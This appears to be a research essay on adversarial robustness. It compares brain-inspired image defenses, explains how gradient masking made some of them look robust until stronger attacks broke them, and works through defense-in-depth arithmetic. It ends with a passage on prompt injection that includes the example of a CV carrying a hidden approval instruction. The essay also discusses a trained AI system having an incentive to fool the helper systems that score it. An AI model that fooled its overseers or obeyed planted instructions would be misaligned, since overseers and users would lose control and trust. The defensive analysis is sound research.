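Theory doesn't settle how hard it is to find a robust classifier, so past attempts are important evidence. Some engineers have built networks that copy parts of the eye and brain, hoping to make them as hard to fool as people. Those tested against strong attacks have done worse than networks given adversarial training, a method that doesn't imitate biology.

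### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers compare robust networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. That network scored about 74% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Progress toward that score was slow. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a network from 2021 that scored 66.10% at the same budget, less than eight percentage points lower. None of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard was published after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting networks.

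On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, researchers usually test at 4/255. Reznik and colleagues used Swin-L, one of the strongest networks. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, it classified 79.7% correctly when they were unaltered and 62.3% correctly under AutoAttack.

These scores apply only to the norm used in the test. *Auto-ART* reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points across ten networks, apparently the drop in accuracy when the attacker can choose among several norms.

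Models that accept both pictures and text have also made mistakes on altered pictures. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) computed image changes that transferred to large models of this kind. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 misidentified many attacked photographs, even when it reasoned at length. Both results are for older models, so it is uncertain how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

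### Designs copied from the eye and brain

The light-sensitive cells of the retina are most densely packed near the center of gaze. Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues copied this uneven sampling in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Their program resamples a picture so that the area around a chosen point keeps more detail than the edges. A network classifies five versions, each centered on a different point, and averages the scores.

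Another design was based on the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to patterns of several sizes. For each point, the program took four crops between 40 and 240 pixels wide, resized them all to 40 pixels and gave each to a separate branch of the network.

The researchers computed their attacks through the whole system, including the resampling. At ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the two designs were as much as 30 percentage points more accurate than the better of two ordinary networks, though in some tests they were no better. The advantage disappeared at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, both designs did worse than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy fell to about zero at 0.05 (about 13/255).

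The small gain seems to be real, because running the attack for up to 1,000 steps hardly lowered accuracy further, and attacks computed on the designs themselves worked much better than attacks transferred from an ordinary network. Uneven sampling also did not reduce ordinary accuracy. It scored 62.90% on the full ImageNet task, compared with 61.28% for the better ordinary network, while the design with four crops scored only 56.32%.

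Vuyyuru and colleagues then tested which part of the retinal design helped. Shrinking the picture evenly and enlarging it again made the network less robust, so the benefit must come from sampling the picture unevenly. They suspect that uneven sampling leads a network to rely on larger features, which are harder to change with small perturbations.

Dapello and colleagues (2020) copied V1 more directly. Their VOneNet puts a fixed simulation of V1 in front of an ordinary network, which learns to classify pictures from the simulation's output. The simulated neurons respond with some randomness, as real ones do, so a fair test has to average over many runs. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say the design improves robustness but criticize it for ignoring the retina.

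*On 1/n neural representation and robustness* copied a statistical pattern from the visual cortex of mice. Activity across many neurons there varies from picture to picture, much more in some directions than in others. The variance in the nth largest direction is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth has about a tenth of the variance of the first. If the variance fell more slowly, fine details would have more influence, and a tiny change to a picture could alter the response a great deal. The paper reports that training networks to have the same pattern made them more robust to attacks.

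However, this pattern describes how responses vary over ordinary pictures, while an attacker looks for the unusual change that has the most effect. A network could match the pattern and still be very sensitive to that change.

### A filter based on the retina

Cells in the retina pass electrical current directly to their neighbors through channels called gap junctions. Yue and colleagues turned this into a filter that processes a picture before a network sees it. The filter has one simulated cell per pixel, whose voltage V changes according to

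c dV/dt = −g_L (V − E) + g Σ (V_j − V) + I

where I is the current produced by the pixel, V_j is the voltage of a neighboring cell, and g is the strength of the gap junctions. The first term, in which g_L is a leak strength, pulls the cell back toward its resting voltage E, and c sets how fast the voltage can change. The sum pulls each cell toward its neighbors, which smooths out isolated differences between pixels. The program simulates 300 milliseconds and uses each cell's peak voltage as the new pixel value.

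The researchers tested the filter with three networks on grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Under a 30-step attack, the networks scored 47.52%, 68.41% and 43.61% with the filter, and about 10% with JPEG compression or fewer brightness levels instead. After training on pictures with random black and white dots, the networks with the filter scored 83.09%, 69.13% and 84.98%.

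Two of those scores are well above the CIFAR-10 record of 74%, but they come from a much weaker test. The researchers computed each attack without the filter and then passed the attacked picture through it. This is closer to a transfer attack than to a white-box attack, because the attacker ignores part of the system.

The researchers later rewrote the filter so that an attack could take it into account, and the filter's benefit disappeared. They conclude that the filter probably hides the information an attacker needs. In another test, finding a change that fooled the filtered network took more than ten times as many steps as with other defenses, but they don't think the change had to be larger.

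Yue and colleagues defend the design by noting that the cortex sends no signals back to the retina, which they suggest benefits the visual system. But an attacker who knows a filter's equations can calculate how each pixel affects the result without such signals. The lack of backward connections would protect people only as long as nobody can write down the equations of their retinas and brains.

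### Why gains can vanish under stronger attacks

The retinal filter is an example of gradient masking. The gradient measures how a small change to each pixel value would affect a network's error. Most white-box attacks follow it, so an attack can fail because the gradient is useless, even when a small change to the image would cause an error.

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction for changing the pixels. A somewhat larger change could still push many values over a rounding boundary and fool the network. The attacker can get a useful gradient by computing it as if the rounding weren't there.

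Randomness can have a similar effect. If a defense adds random noise to each picture, the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Averaging n gradients shrinks the random part by a factor of √n. If the random part of one gradient is ten times as large as the useful part, averaging 100 gradients makes the two parts about equal.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-scale ensemble had both problems. They were inspired by the small, involuntary eye movements that constantly shift the image on the retina, and by the way an object looks more or less blurred depending on where a person looks. Their network receives four copies of each CIFAR-10 picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each with random noise, shifts and changes in color and contrast.

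The design also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the whole network classify a dog as a car, many intermediate layers still classify it as a dog. A method called CrossMax combines their predictions so that no single layer can decide the result. Suppose five layers each score a picture, with positive scores meaning "dog" and negative scores meaning "car". Four give a score of +2, and an attack drives the fifth down to −20. The average is −2.4, which means "car", but the middle score is still +2. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then uses a middle or near-top score for each class instead of the average.

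Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised the scores to 78% and 51%. Attacks also changed the pictures in ways that looked meaningful to people, for instance by drawing features of the class the attacker was targeting. The researchers hypothesized that a network will be robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people.

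In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used the defense's public code to train the version without adversarial training, then attacked it at 8/255. The table gives the percentage of 100 test pictures that the model classified correctly as they improved the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
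| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and a different measure of error | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Of the steps beyond AutoAttack, removing CrossMax lowered accuracy the most on CIFAR-10 (by about 21 percentage points) and the second most on CIFAR-100 (by about 12). The attackers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that network, and then used the resulting images against the original. This worked better than attacking the full defense because CrossMax was hiding the useful gradient. With the retinal filter, by contrast, the attack became effective only when it took the filter into account. A good evaluation therefore has to try attacks that include each part of a defense and attacks that leave it out.

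One hundred pictures is a small sample, but the fall from 62% to 11% is too large to be due to chance. The researchers didn't test the version with adversarial training because its code wasn't public, so the 78% claim has had less scrutiny.

The first version of the evaluation had a programming error that allowed changes to the pictures about ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the error, and the figures in the table are from the corrected version. The researchers recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking the size of the changes with a separate program.

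There were warning signs before anyone broke the defense. Researchers can test an attack by altering a network so that every picture has an adversarial example within the budget. In this test, the original attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defense weren't good evidence of robustness.

Meaningful-looking attacks were not good evidence of robustness either. Attacks on many robust networks look meaningful, but so do attacks on the multi-scale ensemble, which isn't very robust. Zhang and colleagues write that arguments based on human vision can help people develop ideas for a defense, but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

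A good score on AutoAttack leaves doubt about a model's robustness, since AutoAttack failed to break most of the ensemble's answers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims robustness from a learning method based on oscillations and prediction, and describes AutoAttack as the standard tool for testing robustness. A claim like this needs an attack tailored to the new design, preferably by another team.

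Zhang and colleagues count three approaches that have survived such attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing, and certification, which trains a network so that a mathematical proof guarantees its answer within the budget. They had cautiously hoped the ensemble would become the fourth.

Of the five gains reported for designs copied from biology, one small gain held up in its inventors' own checks, two mostly or entirely disappeared under better attacks, and two have not yet been tested as thoroughly. These results are only weak evidence that engineers can learn nothing from the brain, because each design copied one simplified part of a much larger system. But they show that a design needs to be tested for robustness even if it resembles the eye or brain.

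### What a network accepts as a dog

Adversarial training doesn't copy biology, yet adversarially trained networks are better than ordinary ones at producing pictures that mislead people. Perhaps any method that makes a network resist attacks also makes its vision like human vision.

One way to compare the two is to ask how many different pictures count as a dog. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all pictures that it assigns to that class with high confidence:

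PM = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

x is any picture, c is a class such as "dog", and p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to that class. To collect examples, the researchers start with random static and adjust it until this probability is above 90%. They then measure how many directions the resulting pictures vary in.

Their main measure is the participation ratio,

d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

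where λ_j is the variance in direction j. If pictures vary equally in three directions, d is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, d is only about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The participation ratio can be at most 3,072 for CIFAR-10 pictures. It was about 10 for the natural photographs in a class and about 3,060 for a standard network that classified 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. A different measure, based on the distances between neighboring pictures, was about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network.

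The network therefore classifies an enormous variety of pictures as dogs, and most of these pictures look like static to people. Salvatore and colleagues call this "exponential misalignment" because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

They propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the network's set of "cat" pictures extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it. Their simplified model represents the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random among pictures with D values. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the set is about

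(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction in which the set doesn't extend adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

That is a fall in ℓ2 distance from about 22 to 7. An attack at 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7, so it would not reach even the closer set. The simplified model shows why dimension matters but doesn't fully explain why real attacks succeed. The effect was stronger in real networks, where squared distances fell from about 600 toward zero as the dimension rose.

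### The test on 18 networks

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy, including the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of photographs.

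The pictures also changed with robust accuracy. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the samples looked like noise, and the participation ratio for each class was between about 1,400 and 3,000. In a network with 71%, some samples of horses, dogs and deer were recognizable, and these classes had participation ratios of 80 to 140.

The pattern also holds for larger images. An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The ratio for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, was more than 135,000. It was about as large for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", so it seems to depend little on the caption's meaning.

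These results show a correlation. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension and improve robustness separately, and none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. A much better test of the explanation would reduce the dimension directly, without attacked images, and then measure robust accuracy.

### Whether photographs measure human perception

Salvatore and colleagues include no human participants in their comparison and instead use photographs of dogs to represent all the pictures that people would confidently call dogs. But people also recognize dogs in cartoons, silhouettes and noisy pictures. Starting from random noise, Gaziv and colleagues even made pictures in which people usually saw the intended animal. The set of pictures that people would call dogs must therefore be larger than the set of dog photographs, but nobody knows by how much.

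People also tolerate faint changes in any random direction, so strictly speaking, the set of pictures they recognize as dogs extends in all 3,072 directions. This has little effect on the participation ratio, which depends on how far the pictures vary in each direction. Suppose the photographs vary equally in ten directions, with a total variance of 190. Adding random noise with an RMS change of 20 out of 255 would raise the participation ratio only from 10 to about 12. Including cartoons and drawings might raise it much more.

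The researchers also collected the two sets of pictures differently. Photographers chose the natural ones. To find the network's pictures, the researchers started from static and changed it, stopping as soon as the network was confident, which favors pictures that still look like static. A fairer comparison would start from the same static and use people's answers to guide each change until they accepted the picture, although this would take far more answers than the experiments that evolve camouflage.

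A better measurement would probably support the same basic conclusion, because it is hard to believe that people would confidently see a dog in most of the static that an ordinary network labels "dog". But the figures of 10 to 20 describe a collection of photographs, so engineers can't assume that a network must reach that dimension to be as robust as a person.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

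Reznik and colleagues tested people using pictures that contain object-like shapes instead of static. They used four networks with robust accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 4/255. For each pair of networks, they chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched for a picture that one network would confidently classify as a lion and the other as a race car.

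The search didn't alter pixels directly. An image generator turned 130 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusted those numbers over as many as 500 generations to minimize

L = −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first network gives to class A and f₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to class B. The sum is close to zero only when both networks are nearly certain of their different answers. The researchers used six pairs of networks, 56 combinations of classes and three pictures for each, which makes 1,008 pictures.

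Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures with no time limit. On the pictures designed to expose it, each network agreed with people only about half the time, no better than guessing, while the majority judgment of other people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Agreement was no better on pictures clear enough that all ten viewers gave the same answer, ranging from 45.3% to 54.5%.

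These near-chance scores are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one agreed with the viewer on each picture. The average for the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, however well they matched people in general. Even if two networks are each right on 95% of all pictures, a search for their disagreements will find only pictures where one of them is wrong.

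The individual scores could still have differed widely. If one network had judged the pictures as people do, it would have agreed with them about 86% of the time. It would have outscored each of the others on the pictures they shared, so the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that a humanlike network would have stood out, but none of the four did.

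The stronger evidence of a general difference comes from 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't share their own way of responding to the pictures either. This comparison is also biased, because the researchers chose the pictures to make similar networks disagree. It shows that the networks can differ from people, but not how often they do on ordinary photographs.

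### Why robustness doesn't settle where categories end

Adversarial training only trains a network to keep its answer the same when its training pictures change slightly. A picture that isn't close to any of them can get any label without affecting robust accuracy. The disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found are therefore not failures of robustness. A network could in principle score perfectly on RobustBench even if its boundary between lions and cars differed from people's.

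Across the 17 other networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people significantly more. Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust of their 18 CIFAR-10 networks were closer to natural photographs, at least in the number of dimensions. The two results are compatible because the CIFAR-10 networks ranged from very weak to very strong, whereas all 17 ImageNet networks ranked near the top. Seventeen networks are also too few to detect a relationship unless it is fairly strong.

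Robust training seems to make networks more like people, but only up to a point. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what pictures of each class look like, not just how to tell the classes apart. They cite a 2024 study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos in which classifiers based on image generators relied on shape much as people do and made similar mistakes. Nobody has yet shown that such classifiers would agree with people on pictures like these at the scale of ImageNet, or that they would resist white-box attacks.

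This means that a robust machine doesn't have to be humanlike. An engineer who only needs to protect ordinary photographs from small changes can ignore the differences from human vision, but someone who wants a machine to fail only where people fail can't use robust accuracy as the measure of success.

### Copying the brain from recordings

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault and colleagues, proposes training networks to predict large-scale recordings of neurons, so that they copy much more of the brain than just a filter or a sampling pattern.

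A network trained on enough recordings might reproduce mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Earlier designs instead simplified a part of the visual system that seemed important, so their weak results are not strong evidence against training on recordings. This training would be most valuable if human robustness depends on many parts working together, because copying any one of them would then achieve little.

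A network that predicts neurons' responses to ordinary pictures well won't necessarily respond to adversarial attacks as a brain would. The robust networks in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues do reasonably well on ordinary photographs, yet they disagree on about a third of the specially made pictures. Recordings of responses to ordinary photographs could also fit many models, only some of them robust. To choose among these models, researchers would need to record animals' responses to pictures on which the models' predictions differ.

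The choice of neurons also matters, since Guo and colleagues found single recording sites in IT to be no more robust than units in adversarially trained networks. If the robustness comes from how a later area combines signals from many neurons, the recordings have to include both those neurons and the later area. The monkey experiments that used altered pictures to steer neural activity recorded from only about ten to twenty sites at a time.

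A successful digital copy of human vision would face the same tests as any other defense. Brains are noisy and strongly nonlinear, and these properties made the multi-scale ensemble and the retinal filter look robust. An attacker with a digital copy can rerun the same moment thousands of times to average out the noise, and can replace any strongly nonlinear step with a smoother one.

The results so far support Mineault and colleagues' caution about a direct path from neural data to robust networks. They place more hope in new algorithms, which can be easy to try, since uneven sampling needed no new recordings and slightly improved robustness without reducing accuracy. Large-scale recording is a much bigger commitment. A sensible early test would be to train two otherwise identical networks, one with neural recordings and one without, and have an independent team attack both with full access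 to their parameters.

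## What each reading implies for robustness research and for defense in depth

A website that filters uploaded pictures can spend money on a classifier that is harder to fool, or on other safeguards around its existing classifier. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that if people are easily fooled, that might be a reason to take the second approach and build secure systems out of non-robust models. Later experiments allow at least five readings of human robustness, and each suggests a different way to spend the money.

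The choice also depends on how much protection extra safeguards give, which is easier to calculate than how robust people are.

### Safeguards that fail together

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares defense in depth to measures against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail some of the time, but together they can reduce the risk substantially. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are its weaknesses. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

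Suppose the website has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the attacks, which is 0.1%. But suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a flaw that all three share. The fraction of attacks that gets through is then

P = c + (1 − c) rⁿ

where c is the fraction of attacks that defeats every safeguard, r is the chance that a safeguard misses any other attack, and n is the number of safeguards. If c is 5% and each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall, r is about 5.3%, and P comes to 5.01%. That is fifty times as many misses as with independent safeguards, although each safeguard is exactly as good as before.

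The table shows what several changes would achieve.

| Safeguards | Attacks that get through, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Three, failing independently | 100 |
| Three, with a 5% shared flaw | 5,014 |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same flaw | 5,001 |
| The same three, with the shared flaw halved | 2,514 |
| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 30% of all attacks but fails independently | 1,504 |
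| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 10% of all attacks but fails independently | 501 |

A fourth safeguard with the same flaw stops only 13 more attacks, while halving the flaw stops 2,500 more. A fourth safeguard without the flaw stops more still, even if it misses 30% of attacks. For this reason, Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in unusual ways over techniques that fail less often but at the same time as the others. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, and in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated.

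To find out whether the three safeguards share a flaw, the website would have to run the same attacks against all of them. Testing each one separately can't reveal this, because each misses 10% of attacks whether or not they share a flaw. Out of 1,000 attacks, about one should get through all three if the safeguards are independent, and about 50 if they share the flaw. The test is easy to run, but it works only if the 1,000 attacks include the kind that exploits the flaw.

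The calculation also assumes a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who discovers the shared flaw will stop using anything else, and every attack will then succeed. Finding it may not take long. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, someone who tries a new kind of attack each time has an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts, compared with 693 against independent safeguards. Closing an account after ten blocked uploads would therefore be a useful safeguard until the attacker opens more accounts.

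There is little evidence on how often real safeguards fail together. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, provides some from the game of Go. FAR.AI researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and it won 97% of its games. It won only about 3% against two other strong Go programs, but a Go player on the team adapted its strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, could frequently beat one of them. Testing systems only with attacks copied unchanged from another system can therefore greatly understate how many weaknesses they share.

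### When a more robust classifier helps the layers

Robustness research helps a layered system most when the layers share a component. Suppose the website's three safeguards are a classifier, a second classifier that checks the first, and a language model that judges each picture in context. If all three use the same image encoder, a picture that causes an error in the encoder can make all three fail. A more robust encoder would reduce this shared weakness.

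The website might not have to replace the encoder everywhere. An attack has to defeat every layer, so one layer that catches half of the attacks exploiting the shared flaw would halve the number of those attacks that get through. An imperfect robust network is therefore more useful than its score alone would indicate. A network that withstands 60% of the attacks that defeat everything else would be valuable as a third layer, even if it would be a weak defense alone.

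The advice changes if the safeguards already fail independently. Improving one of them so that it misses 5% of attacks instead of 10% reduces the share of attacks that get past all three from 0.1% to 0.05%. Adding a fourth independent safeguard that misses 10% reduces it to 0.01%. If the two options cost the same, the website should add the fourth safeguard. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, which a limit on uploads doesn't do.

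Human reviewers added as an extra layer of defense may not fail independently of a robust classifier. Images computed on adversarially trained networks mislead people far more often than images computed on ordinary ones, so an attack that defeats a robust classifier may also be more likely to mislead the reviewer. The robust classifier still forces the attacker to make larger changes, which a reviewer has a better chance of noticing. A company that combines the two should measure how often both fail on the same image, because multiplying their separate error rates could make the combination look much safer than it is.

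Reviewers have other weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people tend to trust an AI system more than they should, and that human review is often impractical in services with millions of users. A reviewer's judgment is also less independent if they see the classifier's verdict before the picture.

Some layers exist only while a company runs the model itself. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run a copy without the company's filters, account limits or monitoring. More of the protection then has to come from the model, which strengthens the case for robustness research. But robustness can't fully replace the lost layers, because published parameters also make white-box attacks possible and, as the report notes, users can remove a published model's safeguards by training it further.

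### Advice under five readings

The first reading, that people are robust without qualification, would favor long-term research into how human vision works, funded by governments and foundations that can wait for results. Even then, a company launching a product this year would need layers of defense, because it can't buy a human-level classifier. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the results of Gaziv and colleagues, so funders shouldn't rely on it.

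If people are robust only on a narrow range of tasks, the advice depends on the product. A car maker whose cameras have to recognize stop signs and pedestrians has good reason to think a robust classifier is possible, and can reasonably fund research toward one. A hospital has much less reason to expect robustness from a program that reads scans. It would do better to control who can alter a scan before it reaches the program, and to have a doctor check the result against the patient's symptoms.

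Others may conclude that people are robust mainly when they have time to look. That favors systems that can spend more computation on difficult pictures, which suits website operators better than car makers. A slow check can still be affordable. If it costs 100 times as much as the quick check and the website uses it on 2% of pictures, the total cost triples. The website should choose some of those pictures at random, because attackers will try to make theirs look unremarkable.

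Extra computation has not always protected machines from attack. The Go program KataGo chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, and searching more of them is loosely like thinking for longer. FAR.AI's first attack program won 99% of its games when KataGo didn't search at all, but lost when KataGo searched 32 positions. A later attack program won 76% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for it to play far better than people. A buyer should therefore ask how a slow check performs against attacks developed with that check running.

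On the ecological reading, people are robust only to the kinds of deception their ancestors met. Makers of cars and warehouse robots can still learn from human vision, but it gives operators of online services no reason to expect a classifier that withstands computed attacks. These operators may still want adversarial training, which has measurable benefits whether or not people are robust. But they should first limit how often each person can query the classifier, keep the model's parameters secret and watch for repeated failures. Funders should change their minds about this reading if people withstand small computed changes to images that researchers improve from day to day using those people's answers.

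The last reading is that human perception is robust as a whole despite fragile parts, as the recordings from single sites in monkeys' brains suggest. Neuroscientists would then do best to record from many neurons while testing behavior, since the protection would lie in how the brain combines its signals. Engineers could take this as encouragement that they can build a reliable system from unreliable parts. But combining networks isn't enough by itself, since the multi-scale ensemble of Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined many predictions and still failed under stronger attacks. The parts have to fail on different inputs, which defense in depth also requires.

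| Reading | Best investment | Observation that would change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Robust without qualification | Long-term research on human vision, with layers for products launching now | Images that mislead most people, which Gaziv and colleagues may already have produced |
| Robust on a narrow range | Robust classifiers for tasks that people do well, and layers for the rest | Radiologists or other experts reading altered images correctly |
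| Robust given time | Slower checks on doubtful pictures and a random sample of others | Small computed changes misleading people as often after several seconds as after a glance |
| Robust only to ecological threats | Robustness to natural conditions for physical machines, and limits on access and attempts for online services | People withstanding small changes that researchers tailor to them over many days |
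| Robust as a whole despite fragile parts | Research on how the parts combine, and varied safeguards that engineers test together | An animal misnaming objects when researchers steer many of its neurons at once |

More than one of these readings can be true. People might be robust only on familiar objects and only when they have time. A website that filters pictures of weapons could then use both a robust classifier and a slower second check. These recommendations are inferences from laboratory experiments, and nobody has tested them against what companies lose to attacks.

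Under all five readings, a product in use today still needs layered defenses. The readings differ mainly in how much to spend on robustness research as well, and on which tasks.

### What researchers and institutions advise

FAR.AI weighed the same choice in a March 2023 essay about AI more advanced than image classifiers. Many plans for making such systems safe use helper systems to train or inspect a main system. For example, a helper might score the main system's answers, and training would reward high scores. This gives the main system an incentive to find answers that fool the helper, so a fragile helper could make the whole plan fail.

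The essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before "transformative AI" arrived, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never would. These estimates were subjective and used a low standard for "solved", which required only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The essay favored methods that still work when some components fail, because many people were already working on robustness and had made only modest progress.

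The essay suggested that developers keep the main system from experimenting on its helpers and use several very different helpers, so that at least one might raise the alarm. Developers could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and continue training it with the latest helper, which then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same attack. The essay warned that attacks often transfer between systems, so agreement among helpers doesn't prove safety. It also conceded that some small core still has to be trustworthy, so robustness research has a role even in a plan designed to tolerate failure.

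The essay raised the possibility that people also have adversarial examples, but that these are harder to find. The results of Gaziv and colleagues make this seem more likely.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that attacks on general-purpose AI systems succeeded less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. The figures come from the developers and measure how often an attack succeeds within ten attempts. The report describes progress on worst-case robustness as slow. Developers use adversarial training on nearly all of the most advanced models, it finds, and increasingly combine it with filters and monitors. The leading companies are therefore pursuing both robustness and layered defenses, though the report says there is little evidence on how well the safeguards work in everyday use.

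The report suggests that defense in depth may be necessary to prevent some harms, including layers far from the model, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. It describes these options more than it recommends them, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its web page about the report, updated in June 2026, that it makes no specific policy recommendations. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, covers both ways of spending the money, with one chapter on assessing risks and another on building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems.

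Dung and Mai are more willing to say which safeguards belong together. They compare seven techniques for making advanced AI systems behave as people intend against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Three techniques that take few resources to use train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI system, or answers from a weaker supervisor. They share almost all of their failure conditions, partly because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and partly because they all work best when judging an answer is much easier than producing one.

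A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity. Debate could expose a model that only pretends to share human goals, but it fails if the two debaters cooperate against the judge. Representation engineering has roughly the opposite strengths. The two still share a flaw, because both depend on good behavior in training carrying over to new situations.

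These conclusions come from reasoning about the techniques, not from measuring how often they fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Counting joint failures, as in the imagined test of the website's three safeguards, would give much better evidence. Still, their explanation of why the cheap techniques fail together should also apply to image filters. Three filters built from the same pretrained network probably share more weaknesses than a filter and a limit on new accounts do.

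Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that a majority of real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models. An earlier version of the argument, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), says that many threats are either too unlikely to justify a robust model's cost and loss of accuracy, or better handled by defenses outside machine learning. It also identifies cases in which an organization should be concerned enough to want a robust model.

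That advice is sensible for a shop that uses a classifier to sort its own product photographs, since nobody gains much by fooling it, but less convincing for a filter that thousands of people want to get past. Few attacks may have been documented because attackers have easier methods now, or because victims haven't noticed. If other defenses improve, computed attacks could become more attractive.

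### Warnings that prompt injection may be permanent

Systems that read text face an attack called prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the systems process, such as a web page or email. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the application. In December 2025, a British government agency and OpenAI each warned that developers may never completely solve the problem.

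In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that security specialists often mistakenly compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a website form, and the site's database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep a visitor's input separate from the commands. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it has been given, whether that came from its owner or from a stranger. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be totally preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

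David C recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and using ordinary software to limit what it can do. He favors a simple rule from an online discussion that a model reading material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers, for example, shouldn't be able to use tools that a stranger couldn't. He also advises developers to record failed actions, since attackers usually need several attempts to succeed. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model.

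Text that fools the model can't also defeat a limit of this kind, and that property mattered most in the calculation. Software that blocks every payment above $50 never processes the email that led the model to try to send $5,000. A second language model that checks the first may be better at recognizing a suspicious request, but the same text could fool it too.

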